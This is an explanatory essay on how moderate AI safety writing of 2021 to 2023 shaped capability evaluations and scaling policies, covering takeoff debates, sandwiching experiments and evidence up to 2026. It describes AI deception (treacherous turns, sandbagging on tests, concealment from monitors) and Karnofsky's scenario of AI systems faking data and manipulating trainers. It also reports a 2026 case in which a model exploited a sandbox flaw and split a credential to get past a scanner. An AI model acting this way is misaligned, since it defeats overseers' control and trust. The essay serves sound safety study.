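# How moderate AI safety writing of 2021 to 2023 led to evaluations and conditional scaling policies

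## Who the moderate writers were and what they set out to answer

Between 2021 and 2023, some AI safety researchers and some of the philanthropists who funded such work developed a view of advanced AI between despair and indifference. They thought that future AI systems might take control of the world away from people, but that nobody yet knew how likely this was. They also thought that fairly ordinary measures, such as tests, better security and rules shared by several companies, could change the odds. "Moderates" is a convenient label for these writers, who founded no movement and disagreed with each other about many things. By the end of 2023, leading AI companies had published policies much like the moderates' proposals, and governments had begun to take up similar ideas, though it is harder to establish that the writing caused the policies than that they are alike.

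### Misalignment and transformative AI

Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. ARC Evals, a small team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote on its early home page that such aims could be "at odds with a thriving civilization". The team thought somebody might build such a system on purpose, but that one was more likely to arise despite sincere efforts at safety.

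The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, explained for lay readers how that could happen. Developers train modern AI by trial and error: the system attempts a task, receives a signal for how well it did, and adjusts the strengths of the connections in its neural network. After enough rounds it performs well, but nobody can tell why by looking at those connection strengths. If the people grading its answers are themselves wrong about something, training rewards the system for giving them the wrong answer. Over many such cases, it may learn to produce whatever the graders approve of, true or false. Karnofsky argued that a powerful system trained this way would probably end up aiming at some state of the world, in the sense that it would calculate and plan toward it as a chess program does toward checkmate, and that this state would differ from the one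 its developers had in mind. If the system were also capable enough, its plan could include deceiving or overpowering people.

Testing offers limited protection against this, because a system that behaves well and one that conceals its bad behavior can look the same from outside. Karnofsky compared the second kind to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while his sport was cracking down on drugs. He also borrowed an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, in which an eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no résumés or references, only interviews and work trials of the child's own design. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want the money, but all of them can pass the child's interview. This problem matters for a policy program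 built on tests. ARC Evals began instead by testing whether a model was able to do certain dangerous things at all, and left tests of its alignment for later.

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* focused on one version of it, AI systems that can automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. A 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers had produced almost the same figures, but Karnofsky concluded that the researchers had not thought very hard about their answers. Respondents asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median date of around 2061. Another group, asked about the automation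 of all occupations, gave a median of around 2138, even though the first development should bring the second soon after. The moderates were therefore planning for an event that might be fifteen years away or might not happen in their lifetimes.

### The range of opinion around 2022

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held the most pessimistic of the well-known positions. MIRI is a nonprofit whose stated goal is a good long-term future for humanity, and in particular better odds of a safe transition to a world with very advanced AI. It later ranked policy and communications ahead of research. In April 2022 its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, advised readers to aim to die with dignity because he no longer expected humanity to survive. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022), published on June 5, gave a fuller argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argued that powerful systems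 would face situations unlike any in their training, that people could not inspect the systems' inner workings well enough to check them, and that the field was making no meaningful progress on either problem.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that ordinary human science could solve every difficulty on his list given a hundred years and unlimited retries, though readers often take him to be claiming that alignment is impossible. He worried about the "first critical try", because once a system is capable of killing everyone, an error in its design leaves nobody to correct it, and he saw no sign that researchers would be ready in time. Much of the disagreement with the moderates is about this point, because several of their proposals depend on learning from weaker systems before the dangerous ones arrive.

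People at the other end saw no danger worth discussing. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) wrote that the average online argument was between someone who put the risk of human extinction at zero and someone who put it at any other number. Among people who did worry, the estimates he collected in March 2023 ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher William MacAskill, through 10–20% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, to more than 90% for Yudkowsky. The average for people working on alignment was about 30%, and Alexander said 33% if forced to give a number.

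These numbers are less reliable than they look. The figure for Yudkowsky is Alexander's impression of his view, and the 50% he listed for Karnofsky was for what Alexander described as a somewhat related question. Even one person's figures vary a lot with the wording. In 2023 Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity would somehow ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He added that his estimates changed from day to day.

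Karnofsky set his own boundary in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, where he expressed little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. That range is too wide to define the moderates well, since someone at 15% has about as much in common with the dismissive camp as with someone at 85%. The moderates are easier to identify by what they concluded from their uncertainty. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding takeover even if safety research hardly grew, and inferred that any improvement on that baseline was worth having. He claimed no originality for the view and said he leaned heavily on conversations with Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman, which suggests that the ideas spread partly through conversation.

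### The writers and their interests

Karnofsky wrote more of the strategic essays than anyone else, mostly on his blog, *Cold Takes*. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which by 2025 had directed more than $4 billion in grants. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he led the foundation for seven years and sat on OpenAI's board for four of them. Cotra worked for him as a researcher. Her report on "biological anchors" estimates when transformative AI might arrive, and he found it more informative than any other forecast.

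Christiano had a technical background. He received a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models. By December 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed him, he was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looked for ways to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. Beth Barnes ran ARC Evals, a project within ARC that was largely separate from its other research and later became an independent organization, METR. The other moderate writers were safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, who had access to the strongest models and wrote or co-wrote many of the papers and policies that followed. They included Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, and Toby Shevlane of DeepMind, the first author of a much-cited 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks.

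The people involved formed a small group and had stakes in one another's work. In its early period, ARC Evals named two partners whose models it evaluated, Anthropic and OpenAI, and two advisers, Christiano and Karnofsky. Christiano had been a team leader at OpenAI. Karnofsky had sat on OpenAI's board, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. Both companies therefore had ties to ARC Evals' advisers, so the early evaluations were not the work of industry outsiders. That is not evidence that anyone distorted a result, and ARC Evals itself held that a company should not be the only one to decide whether to build or release a system that might cause a global catastrophe.

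In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time. Much of his job concerns its responsible scaling policy, the document in which the company sets out what safeguards it will attach to what capabilities. He told 80,000 Hours that he was "not exactly a neutral party" and would not have seemed neutral at a nonprofit either. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake in the company at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds. Karnofsky called the worry about bias legitimate. He said that he had never cared much about money, that he did not expect anyone to believe him on this, and that people should weigh his arguments with his incentives in mind. (Wiblin had a disclosure to make too: Open Philanthropy is the largest donor to 80,000 Hours.)

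The family tie goes back to Anthropic's founding in 2021, so it covers nearly all of the writing discussed here, and the 2025 move only made it more direct. It should matter most to how readers judge Karnofsky's argument that careful companies ought to keep building at the frontier, because a rule that lets development continue while safeguards keep pace leaves Anthropic in business, and a general halt might not. In the same interview, however, he said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development and require a strong safety case before going further, which counts against a purely financial reading. He believes that most developers think differently and would carry on regardless, a claim readers can examine without trusting him.

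### The problem they faced

Karnofsky approached AI strategy as a grantmaker who was unsure what to fund. In *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, he explained that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. For example, a grant that strengthens a careful AI company looks wise if the main danger is that a reckless rival builds powerful AI first, but it makes things worse if the main danger is the race itself. To choose between such grants, he wanted better answers to questions like how serious the threat from misaligned AI is, which are hard to answer about a technology that may be decades away. He proposed nearcasting, which means working through strategic questions as if transformative AI were going to arrive in a world much like today's.

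The main events of the period fall into a short sequence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic; Christiano founds ARC; Karnofsky publishes his forecasts of transformative AI |
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky publishes his list of reasons to expect catastrophe |
| August 2022 | Karnofsky introduces nearcasting |
| December 2022 | *High-level hopes for AI alignment* appears |
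| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, after ARC Evals has tested early versions; *Success without dignity* appears |
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first responsible scaling policy; ARC Evals publishes a general account of such policies |
| November 2023 | Governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit |

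In the program that emerged in these years, evaluators test the most capable new models for abilities that would enable serious harm, such as obtaining money and computing power and copying themselves without human help. The developer states in advance which safeguards each ability requires, and it stops training or releasing stronger models if evaluators find the ability before the safeguards are ready. Someone outside the company checks that it keeps these commitments, at first under voluntary standards and later, if governments act, under law. Development continues as long as the required safeguards are in place, so a company could join the program without stopping work.

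## The expectation that AI progress will be gradual and visible

A company that tests its models, and adds safeguards when a test finds something dangerous, is counting on the danger to appear in a weak form first. Suppose it tests each new model for the ability to copy itself onto other machines, and has promised much tighter security once a model gets partway. If one model fails at nearly every step and the next manages half of them, the company gets its warning. If the next model can instead do all of it and cover its tracks, the company gets no warning until the danger is already present. The moderates' program therefore depends on the premise that danger grows in steps small enough for people to see. This premise is central to the debate about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to far more capable AI.

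### What "slow takeoff" means

The argument over whether AI progress will be gradual predates the moderates. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to arrive the way the Industrial Revolution did, with each invention helping people build the next. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom later classified the possibilities by how long the takeoff would last. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how technologies develop, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

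Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* proposed a different test, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano put recent world growth at 3–4% a year, which doubles output in about twenty years. His "slow" takeoff is thus roughly five times faster than ordinary growth, and Bostrom would probably have called it moderate.

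A takeoff that is slow in this sense can still be alarming. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labor, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, a little over 1% of human output, and the total was about 1. With a little growth in human output, the total doubles over those four years, before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI output went from about 1% of human output to three times human output in only five years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the total would have risen by only an eighth when its first one-year doubling began, and the takeoff would count as fast.

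Capability tests need a dangerous ability to appear in partial form, in a model somebody is testing, some months before another model has it in full. They don't need the world economy to double, so a fast takeoff could meet this condition if the signs appeared in laboratory results rather than economic statistics. Karnofsky's nearcasting scenario is an example, in which a company's leaders have good reason to think transformative AI is perhaps a year away, though little else has changed. He pointed out that this implies a fast takeoff, and said that reality would probably be slower, though still much faster than most people imagine. He kept the assumption partly because a sudden transition is easier to picture, and partly because he thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive suddenly if it arrived soon. The scenario doesn't require years of economic upheaval, but it does require the leaders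 to know how close transformative AI is.

### The exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky

On September 14, 2021, Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* section by section in a chat channel and then argued with Christiano until after midnight. The exchange was bad-tempered in places, but the transcript MIRI published remains one of the fullest statements of both positions.

Christiano's best argument is that companies would have a financial incentive to build weaker systems first. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for a system that could only transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. He accepted that technology sometimes jumps. DeepMind's AlphaGo was far better at the board game Go than earlier programs,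 but he attributed this to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers, who had left many easy gains unclaimed. He expected that by the time AI was close to dangerous, the industry would have trillions of dollars of accumulated research behind it, and such gains would be hard to find.

He reasoned the same way about AI that improves AI. At some point AI tools would double the productivity of the whole research field. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. AI would overtake human researchers at about the time it matched their speed, when its usefulness was doubling in roughly a year rather than weeks. If a later system could remake itself in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and that earlier system would already have started the takeoff.

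Yudkowsky replied that small changes in a technology can produce huge changes in what it does. For example, a nuclear chain reaction dies away if each fission causes an average of 0.999 new fissions, but grows if each causes 1.001. He noted that the first reactor's only nearly critical predecessor was the same pile an hour earlier. He also pointed to chimpanzees, which by his estimate have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment.

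Christiano answered the chimpanzee case in the original essay by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas engineers will select AI systems for usefulness, so it should increase more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this gave a reason why AI *might* differ from the primates but no evidence that it would. He argued that the existence of humans shows that a fairly small change to a chimp-like brain can open up many new abilities at once, and that AI developers might stumble on a similar change.

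This seems right, but it establishes only that a jump is possible. AI Impacts' own assessment, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Large jumps are very rare in technology generally, and the assessment finds no convincing argument that they are more likely in AI, though it calls the question open. That favors Christiano, but a policy meant to prevent catastrophe also has to allow for a large jump, even if it is less likely.

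Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about where progress would be visible. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until everybody died, because regulation and slow adoption would keep AI out of most of the economy. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day, and the remaining time went to getting permission to sell it. If he's right, Christiano's economic definition is a poor warning system. The objection applies much less to capability triggers, because a company can test its models internally without waiting for regulators.

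Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into bets and failed. Christiano expected revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky shouldn't get credit afterward for predicting events when his view allowed nearly anything. The complaint is fair, though it doesn't make the view false. In a later session, also published by MIRI, Yudkowsky said he thought EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI, if the reports about it were true. He had earlier credited Christiano with "an iota of evidence" from another result.

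*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, came closer to Yudkowsky's view on speed. Christiano thought that once AI had a large effect on the world, an unrecognizably transformed world was more likely years away than decades, with a real chance that it was only months away. He also said that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup. He still rejected the idea of systems that hide their abilities until they can strike, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, and that training would select against any system that held back. So before an AI could design molecular machines, people would have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

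That argument is stronger for abilities that developers reward, such as writing code or doing science, than for abilities nobody wants to sell. For example, training does little to reward a model for showing how well it can deceive its operators, so evaluators can't assume that the ordinary pressure to perform will reveal that ability.

### Continuity, measurement and response

People who say there will be warning signs as AI advances often mean that progress is continuous, that somebody can measure it, and that people will act on what they see. A capability trigger works only if all three claims are true, and any one of them can be false even when the other two are true.

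If AI progress isn't continuous, one round of training could carry a model from harmless to dangerous, even if the tests are accurate and managers are ready to stop. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* described a mixed case in which AI improves predictably for years and then jumps because developers find a way to generate much better training data. It would then be hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet far more capable than people, and some plans for defending against misaligned AI depend on stopping there.

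Progress can also be continuous and still too fast. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* opens by comparing it to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but dangerous to ski down. The essay reviews a model by Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. How much a model improves between tests is what matters for a testing program, and developers have some control over that because they can test more often.

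People could also cause a sudden jump in AI progress. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day changed their minds. This complicates any program that includes halts, since restarting after a long halt might release a lot of progress at once.

Measurement can fail even when ability grows smoothly. During the 2021 exchange, Christiano asked whether one could track how fast the field improved each year, and Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano suggested the falling amount of computing power needed for a fixed task, or the rising quality of results at a fixed budget. For Go he suggested Elo ratings, which rank players by their wins and losses, though both men doubted that Elo would mean much far above human level. All of these measure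 general progress, which a company could track very well without knowing how close its model was to one particular danger. Yudkowsky also thought the fatal system might be an odd prototype outside the industry's mainstream, where evaluators focused on the best-known models might not look.

Karnofsky called another obstacle the "King Lear problem". In Shakespeare's play, Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and learns what they are like only when they no longer need his favor. Karnofsky argued that you can't easily tell how someone will behave with power over you from how they behave without it. Developers who catch an AI system misbehaving can train the behavior away, but the training may teach it to misbehave only when nobody can stop it. Running more of the usual tests won't help much, because none of them gives the system a real chance to take control. He suggested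 that researchers might one day manipulate a system's internal workings to simulate such a chance and watch what it did.

ARC Evals' tests avoid part of the problem by measuring what a model *can* do, but a model trying to pass as harmless could do badly on purpose. In Yudkowsky's version of the worry, a system's behavior changes suddenly without a sudden change in its ability. A system that could conceal 95% of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect its operators to catch it. A system certain that it could conceal everything could act. Someone watching only its behavior would get no warning before a catastrophe.

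Christiano and Yudkowsky were closest on the last claim, that people will respond. Christiano wrote in 2022 that there might be no "fire alarm", an event that convinces everyone of the danger, and that even if a consensus formed, the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, but the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence. Yudkowsky also cited the pandemic, as evidence that governments can be alarmed and still fail to take the useful measures. He also expected people to misread the signs. When an early system began to avoid actions its operators would object to, he thought its operators would most likely congratulate themselves on how well-behaved it was.

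A company can reduce the need to reach a consensus under pressure by deciding in advance which test results will require action and what it will do in response. It still has to interpret the results, and much of the evidence may be too ambiguous to show whether a model is safe or dangerous.

### The measurement record up to September 2026

World output has never doubled in four years, so nobody can yet say whether takeoff will be slow in Christiano's sense. People can already give a partial answer to the narrower question of whether AI has improved steadily and whether outsiders could follow its progress.

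The evidence for steady progress is fairly good. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. In a September 2026 note, Epoch AI put the pace of the best models since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an undated Epoch AI analysis with data to December 2025, found growth about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. That acceleration is compatible with Christiano's view. But a combined score can rise smoothly while one ability improves suddenly, and nobody knows how many points separate a safe model from a dangerous one.

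METR, the former ARC Evals, uses a more concrete measure. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4's horizon at under four minutes and GPT-5's at about three and a half hours, and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. It later found that its modelling had inflated recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, so a company that tested annually would see large jumps even if progress were perfectly smooth.

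In 2026, models became too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026, it reported that its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. METR had apparently published no newer time horizon by early September. Epoch AI's index kept rising at its usual pace over the same months, so the problem was probably with METR's measurements rather than a break in the continuity of progress. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make because somebody has to establish how long each one takes a skilled person. Until METR has them, a company that promised to add a safeguard at a horizon of one working week could not reliably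 tell from this measure when to add it.

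## Learning from current models: iterative deployment and empirical alignment research

If AI progress is gradual, developers will have some time between the first signs of danger and the danger itself. The moderates hoped to use that time to learn from current models how to make later ones safe. Weak models offer something like the retries that Yudkowsky thought the field would lack, because a mistake with a weak model usually does limited harm and leaves people able to correct it.

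Developers try to learn from current models by releasing them in stages and watching what happens, or by running experiments in which a current model stands in for a later, more dangerous one. A company can do one without the other. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

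### Releasing models in stages

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. The company releases a model, often to a limited group first, watches how people use it, adjusts the model and the rules for using it, and then widens access or releases something stronger. In March 2022 it described what it had learned from selling access to GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It had written its early rules with risks such as political disinformation in mind, and then found customers producing spam for dubious medical products, which it had considered much less when assessing risks.

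In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, applied the same reasoning to far more powerful systems in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that releasing weaker versions first would leave fewer situations in which people have only one chance to get things right, and would give the public and governments time to adapt and regulate. He accepted that the balance between benefits and risks could change, for example if releases sped up an unsafe race, and said OpenAI would then change its plans.

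Iterative deployment works well for harms that users cause in the open. Spam is easy to recognize, and a company can cut off the customer who sends it. It works less well for faults that appear only when a system is powerful. A company also can't easily take back a public release once it has prompted competitors to hurry. And customers tend to report the problems that bother them, which may not include the ones that lead to catastrophe.

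### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed experiments closer to the eventual problem of supervising systems more capable than everyone. She called a model narrowly superhuman if it had the potential to outperform some group of people at a particular task. GPT-3, for instance, had learned from a huge amount of text about illness and could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue whatever text it received, so it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra asked how people who know less than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell it was the best.

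She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, which have no simple formula for scoring the answers. The board game Go doesn't qualify, even though programs play it better than any human, because a win or a loss gives an exact training signal.

Her design, sandwiching, starts with a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another. A coding model, for example, might be better than people who can't program and worse than professional engineers. The engineers train the model with their own demonstrations and feedback, and the result sets the standard. People who can't program then try to train the model to the same standard without the engineers' help. They can ask it to explain its code in simpler terms, divide a problem among many people, or train other models to help them judge the answers. If they succeed, they have found a way to supervise a model that knows more than they do.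 Researchers need the engineers to check whether a method worked, and no one will be able to do this once models surpass every expert, so they have to find out which methods work before then.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. (Scalable oversight is supervision that still works when a system outperforms its supervisors.) They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one largely from practice exams, up to professional level, and the other testing understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes for each story question, too little to read the story, so they had to rely on a chatbot that often made mistakes. They could question it however they liked, for example by repeating a question and looking for contradictions, but they could not retrain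 it. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

With the chatbot's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. But there were only ten participants, five for each task, and the researchers excluded one from each group. Working alone, the person excluded from the exam questions scored 84%, against 57% for the other four, and the person excluded from the reading task scored 89%, against 49%. Excluding them was reasonable, because both had beaten the model and the design calls for supervisors less capable than the model, but the results then depend on eight people.

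The more serious limitation is that the chatbot, though unreliable, had no incentive to mislead. Bowman and colleagues suggested that debate, in which a model must argue for a wrong answer as persuasively as it can, would be a harder test. They ultimately wanted methods that non-experts could apply correctly on the first attempt, without an expert checking afterward. The experiment is far from that situation, which Yudkowsky called the first critical try.

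Cotra expected critics to say that making models more useful is just product development, and that impressive results would attract more money to AI. She replied that sandwiching deliberately does without the best available judges, whom a business would hire. She also estimated that the world spent about a hundred times as much on AI as on the kind of research she was proposing. Each extra dollar for that research would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion, which she thought unlikely. This seems less unlikely since ChatGPT, because OpenAI built it with training on human feedback, one of the techniques she wanted researchers to improve. In 2023 Anthropic noted that people in AI safety still often debated whether developing the technique had been safety research, though Anthropic believed it had.

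### Anthropic's plan for easy and hard versions of the problem

Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on March 8, 2023. It admitted that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, started its plan from that uncertainty, and set out three possibilities.

| How hard alignment turns out to be | What Anthropic expected to do |
|---|---|
| Easy: existing training techniques are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, and perhaps help policymakers with misuse and economic disruption |
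| Intermediate: catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them to other developers |
| Very hard: people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves | Gather evidence that safety techniques fail, and urge the world to stop building such systems |

Anthropic expected its research to matter most in the intermediate case. It also warned that a world in which alignment is very hard might look like one in which it is easy until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that it should act as if it might be in the hard case unless it had enough evidence to the contrary. Good behavior from current models is weak evidence against the hard case, because it would be likely in both cases. So besides inventing new methods, the company wanted to study whether its training methods worked,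 partly by examining the inner workings of neural networks.

The document also defended building the most capable models, arguing that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods, including debate, work only with large models. It added that large models differ in kind from small ones and that models sometimes change suddenly as they grow. These differences are a good reason to study the newest model, but they also make findings from this year's model less likely to hold for next year's. The case for building such models was convenient for Anthropic, which builds them, and the company acknowledged that working at the frontier could accelerate dangerous technology. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organization evaluate its models.

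### When training hides the fault

Lessons from weak models may stop applying once a system can deceive or overpower its supervisors. Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (January 2023) illustrates this objection with a story. It begins with customer-service systems that give false information or insult people. Companies create situations that provoke these faults and train the systems to avoid them. As the faults become rare, some observers conclude that the market has solved the safety problem, because nobody can sell an unsafe product.

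A few years later, AI systems do much of the scientific research. Some fake data to make their new algorithms look better than the old ones. Others, assigned to find profitable trading strategies, break into bank accounts, and some manipulate the people training them into giving better feedback. The companies respond as they did before, and the number of known incidents falls again. But this time, the systems have mostly learned from the training how not to get caught. Systems that used to steal at every opportunity now steal only when they expect that nobody will ever find out, and they plan further ahead to find chances to do so.

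Karnofsky includes an argument between two people at this stage. One has a chart showing incidents becoming less frequent as models become more powerful, and projects that a big enough model would essentially never cause one. The other points out that the chart would look the same if systems were getting better at concealment. They can't settle the argument because researchers still can't read the systems' internal workings. When researchers later get better at this, the readings suggest that many systems seek power whenever they can do so undetected. But people dispute the readings, and by then AI is advancing too fast for anyone to stop it.

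Karnofsky wrote the story to help readers picture the danger, and it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. He said his argument for worrying was nowhere near watertight, since trial-and-error training might work as intended. But the story does show a flaw in relying on the chart, because a falling number of incidents is reassuring only if people's ability to detect misbehavior keeps up with the systems' ability to hide it. Even perfect detection wouldn't solve the King Lear problem, which is that nobody can safely test how a system behaves once it has power.

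Cotra had considered an extreme case of this objection, the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well because it knows it is in training and causes a catastrophe once it is free. She admitted her projects were not designed to address it. But she thought "mini-treachery" would probably come first, and that researchers could look for settings where it was likely and study it there. She also thought much of the risk came from more mundane failures, such as supervisors rewarding the wrong behavior, which experiments on current models could still help with.

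Her prediction requires a period in which AI systems try to deceive people and do it badly. Yudkowsky doubted that people would see many such attempts, because a system able to judge its chances would wait until it could succeed. They disagree about whether systems will start to misbehave before they can reliably judge whether they will get away with it.

Karnofsky proposed improving supervision along with the models. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), he suggested breaking hard tasks into pieces that a supervisor can check, having AI systems argue against each other, and basing rewards partly on a network's internal state. Developers could also impose especially large penalties for the misbehavior that is hardest to detect, to make up for the cases they miss. He knew of no method that would clearly and reliably make a system honest, and recommended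 trying several.

### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which deployment revealed what testing had missed. The company had given staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one task, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox meant to isolate it, then made the GitHub submission. In another task, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions when a scanner blocked it for using an access credential. It then split the credential into two disguised fragments and put them back together when the program ran.

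OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It trained the model to keep track of its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the model's work as a whole and can interrupt it. When staff replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In July 2026, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

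This supports the case for iterative deployment, although the trial also affected people outside the company. Before OpenAI closed the public submission, competitors on the benchmark had seen the model's method and used it in their own entries. As in Karnofsky's story, a company found faults, trained against them and then saw fewer. OpenAI did improve its detection as well as the model's behavior, as Karnofsky had recommended. But the model had stated, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was splitting the credential to get around the scanner. OpenAI can't learn from replaying known incidents whether its monitor would catch a model that did not state such plans.

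AI systems may also be able to do some of the experimental work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour and shared the results. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on three tests of general ability. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

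One of their findings bears directly on Karnofsky's story. Improvements generalized when the agents trained a model against three to five different benchmarks, but not when they trained it against only one. So a fault that disappears from one test may well remain elsewhere, and varied tests make a superficial fix harder. But the improvements were only shown to generalize to other tests, and models this small were probably incapable of the long-term planning that Karnofsky feared.

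The agents also outperformed 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 scored attempts.

In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had been through only part of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best method had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is close to what the moderates hoped for, which was that one generation of AI would help align the next. However, the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace, and the experiment measured only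 those ten faults.

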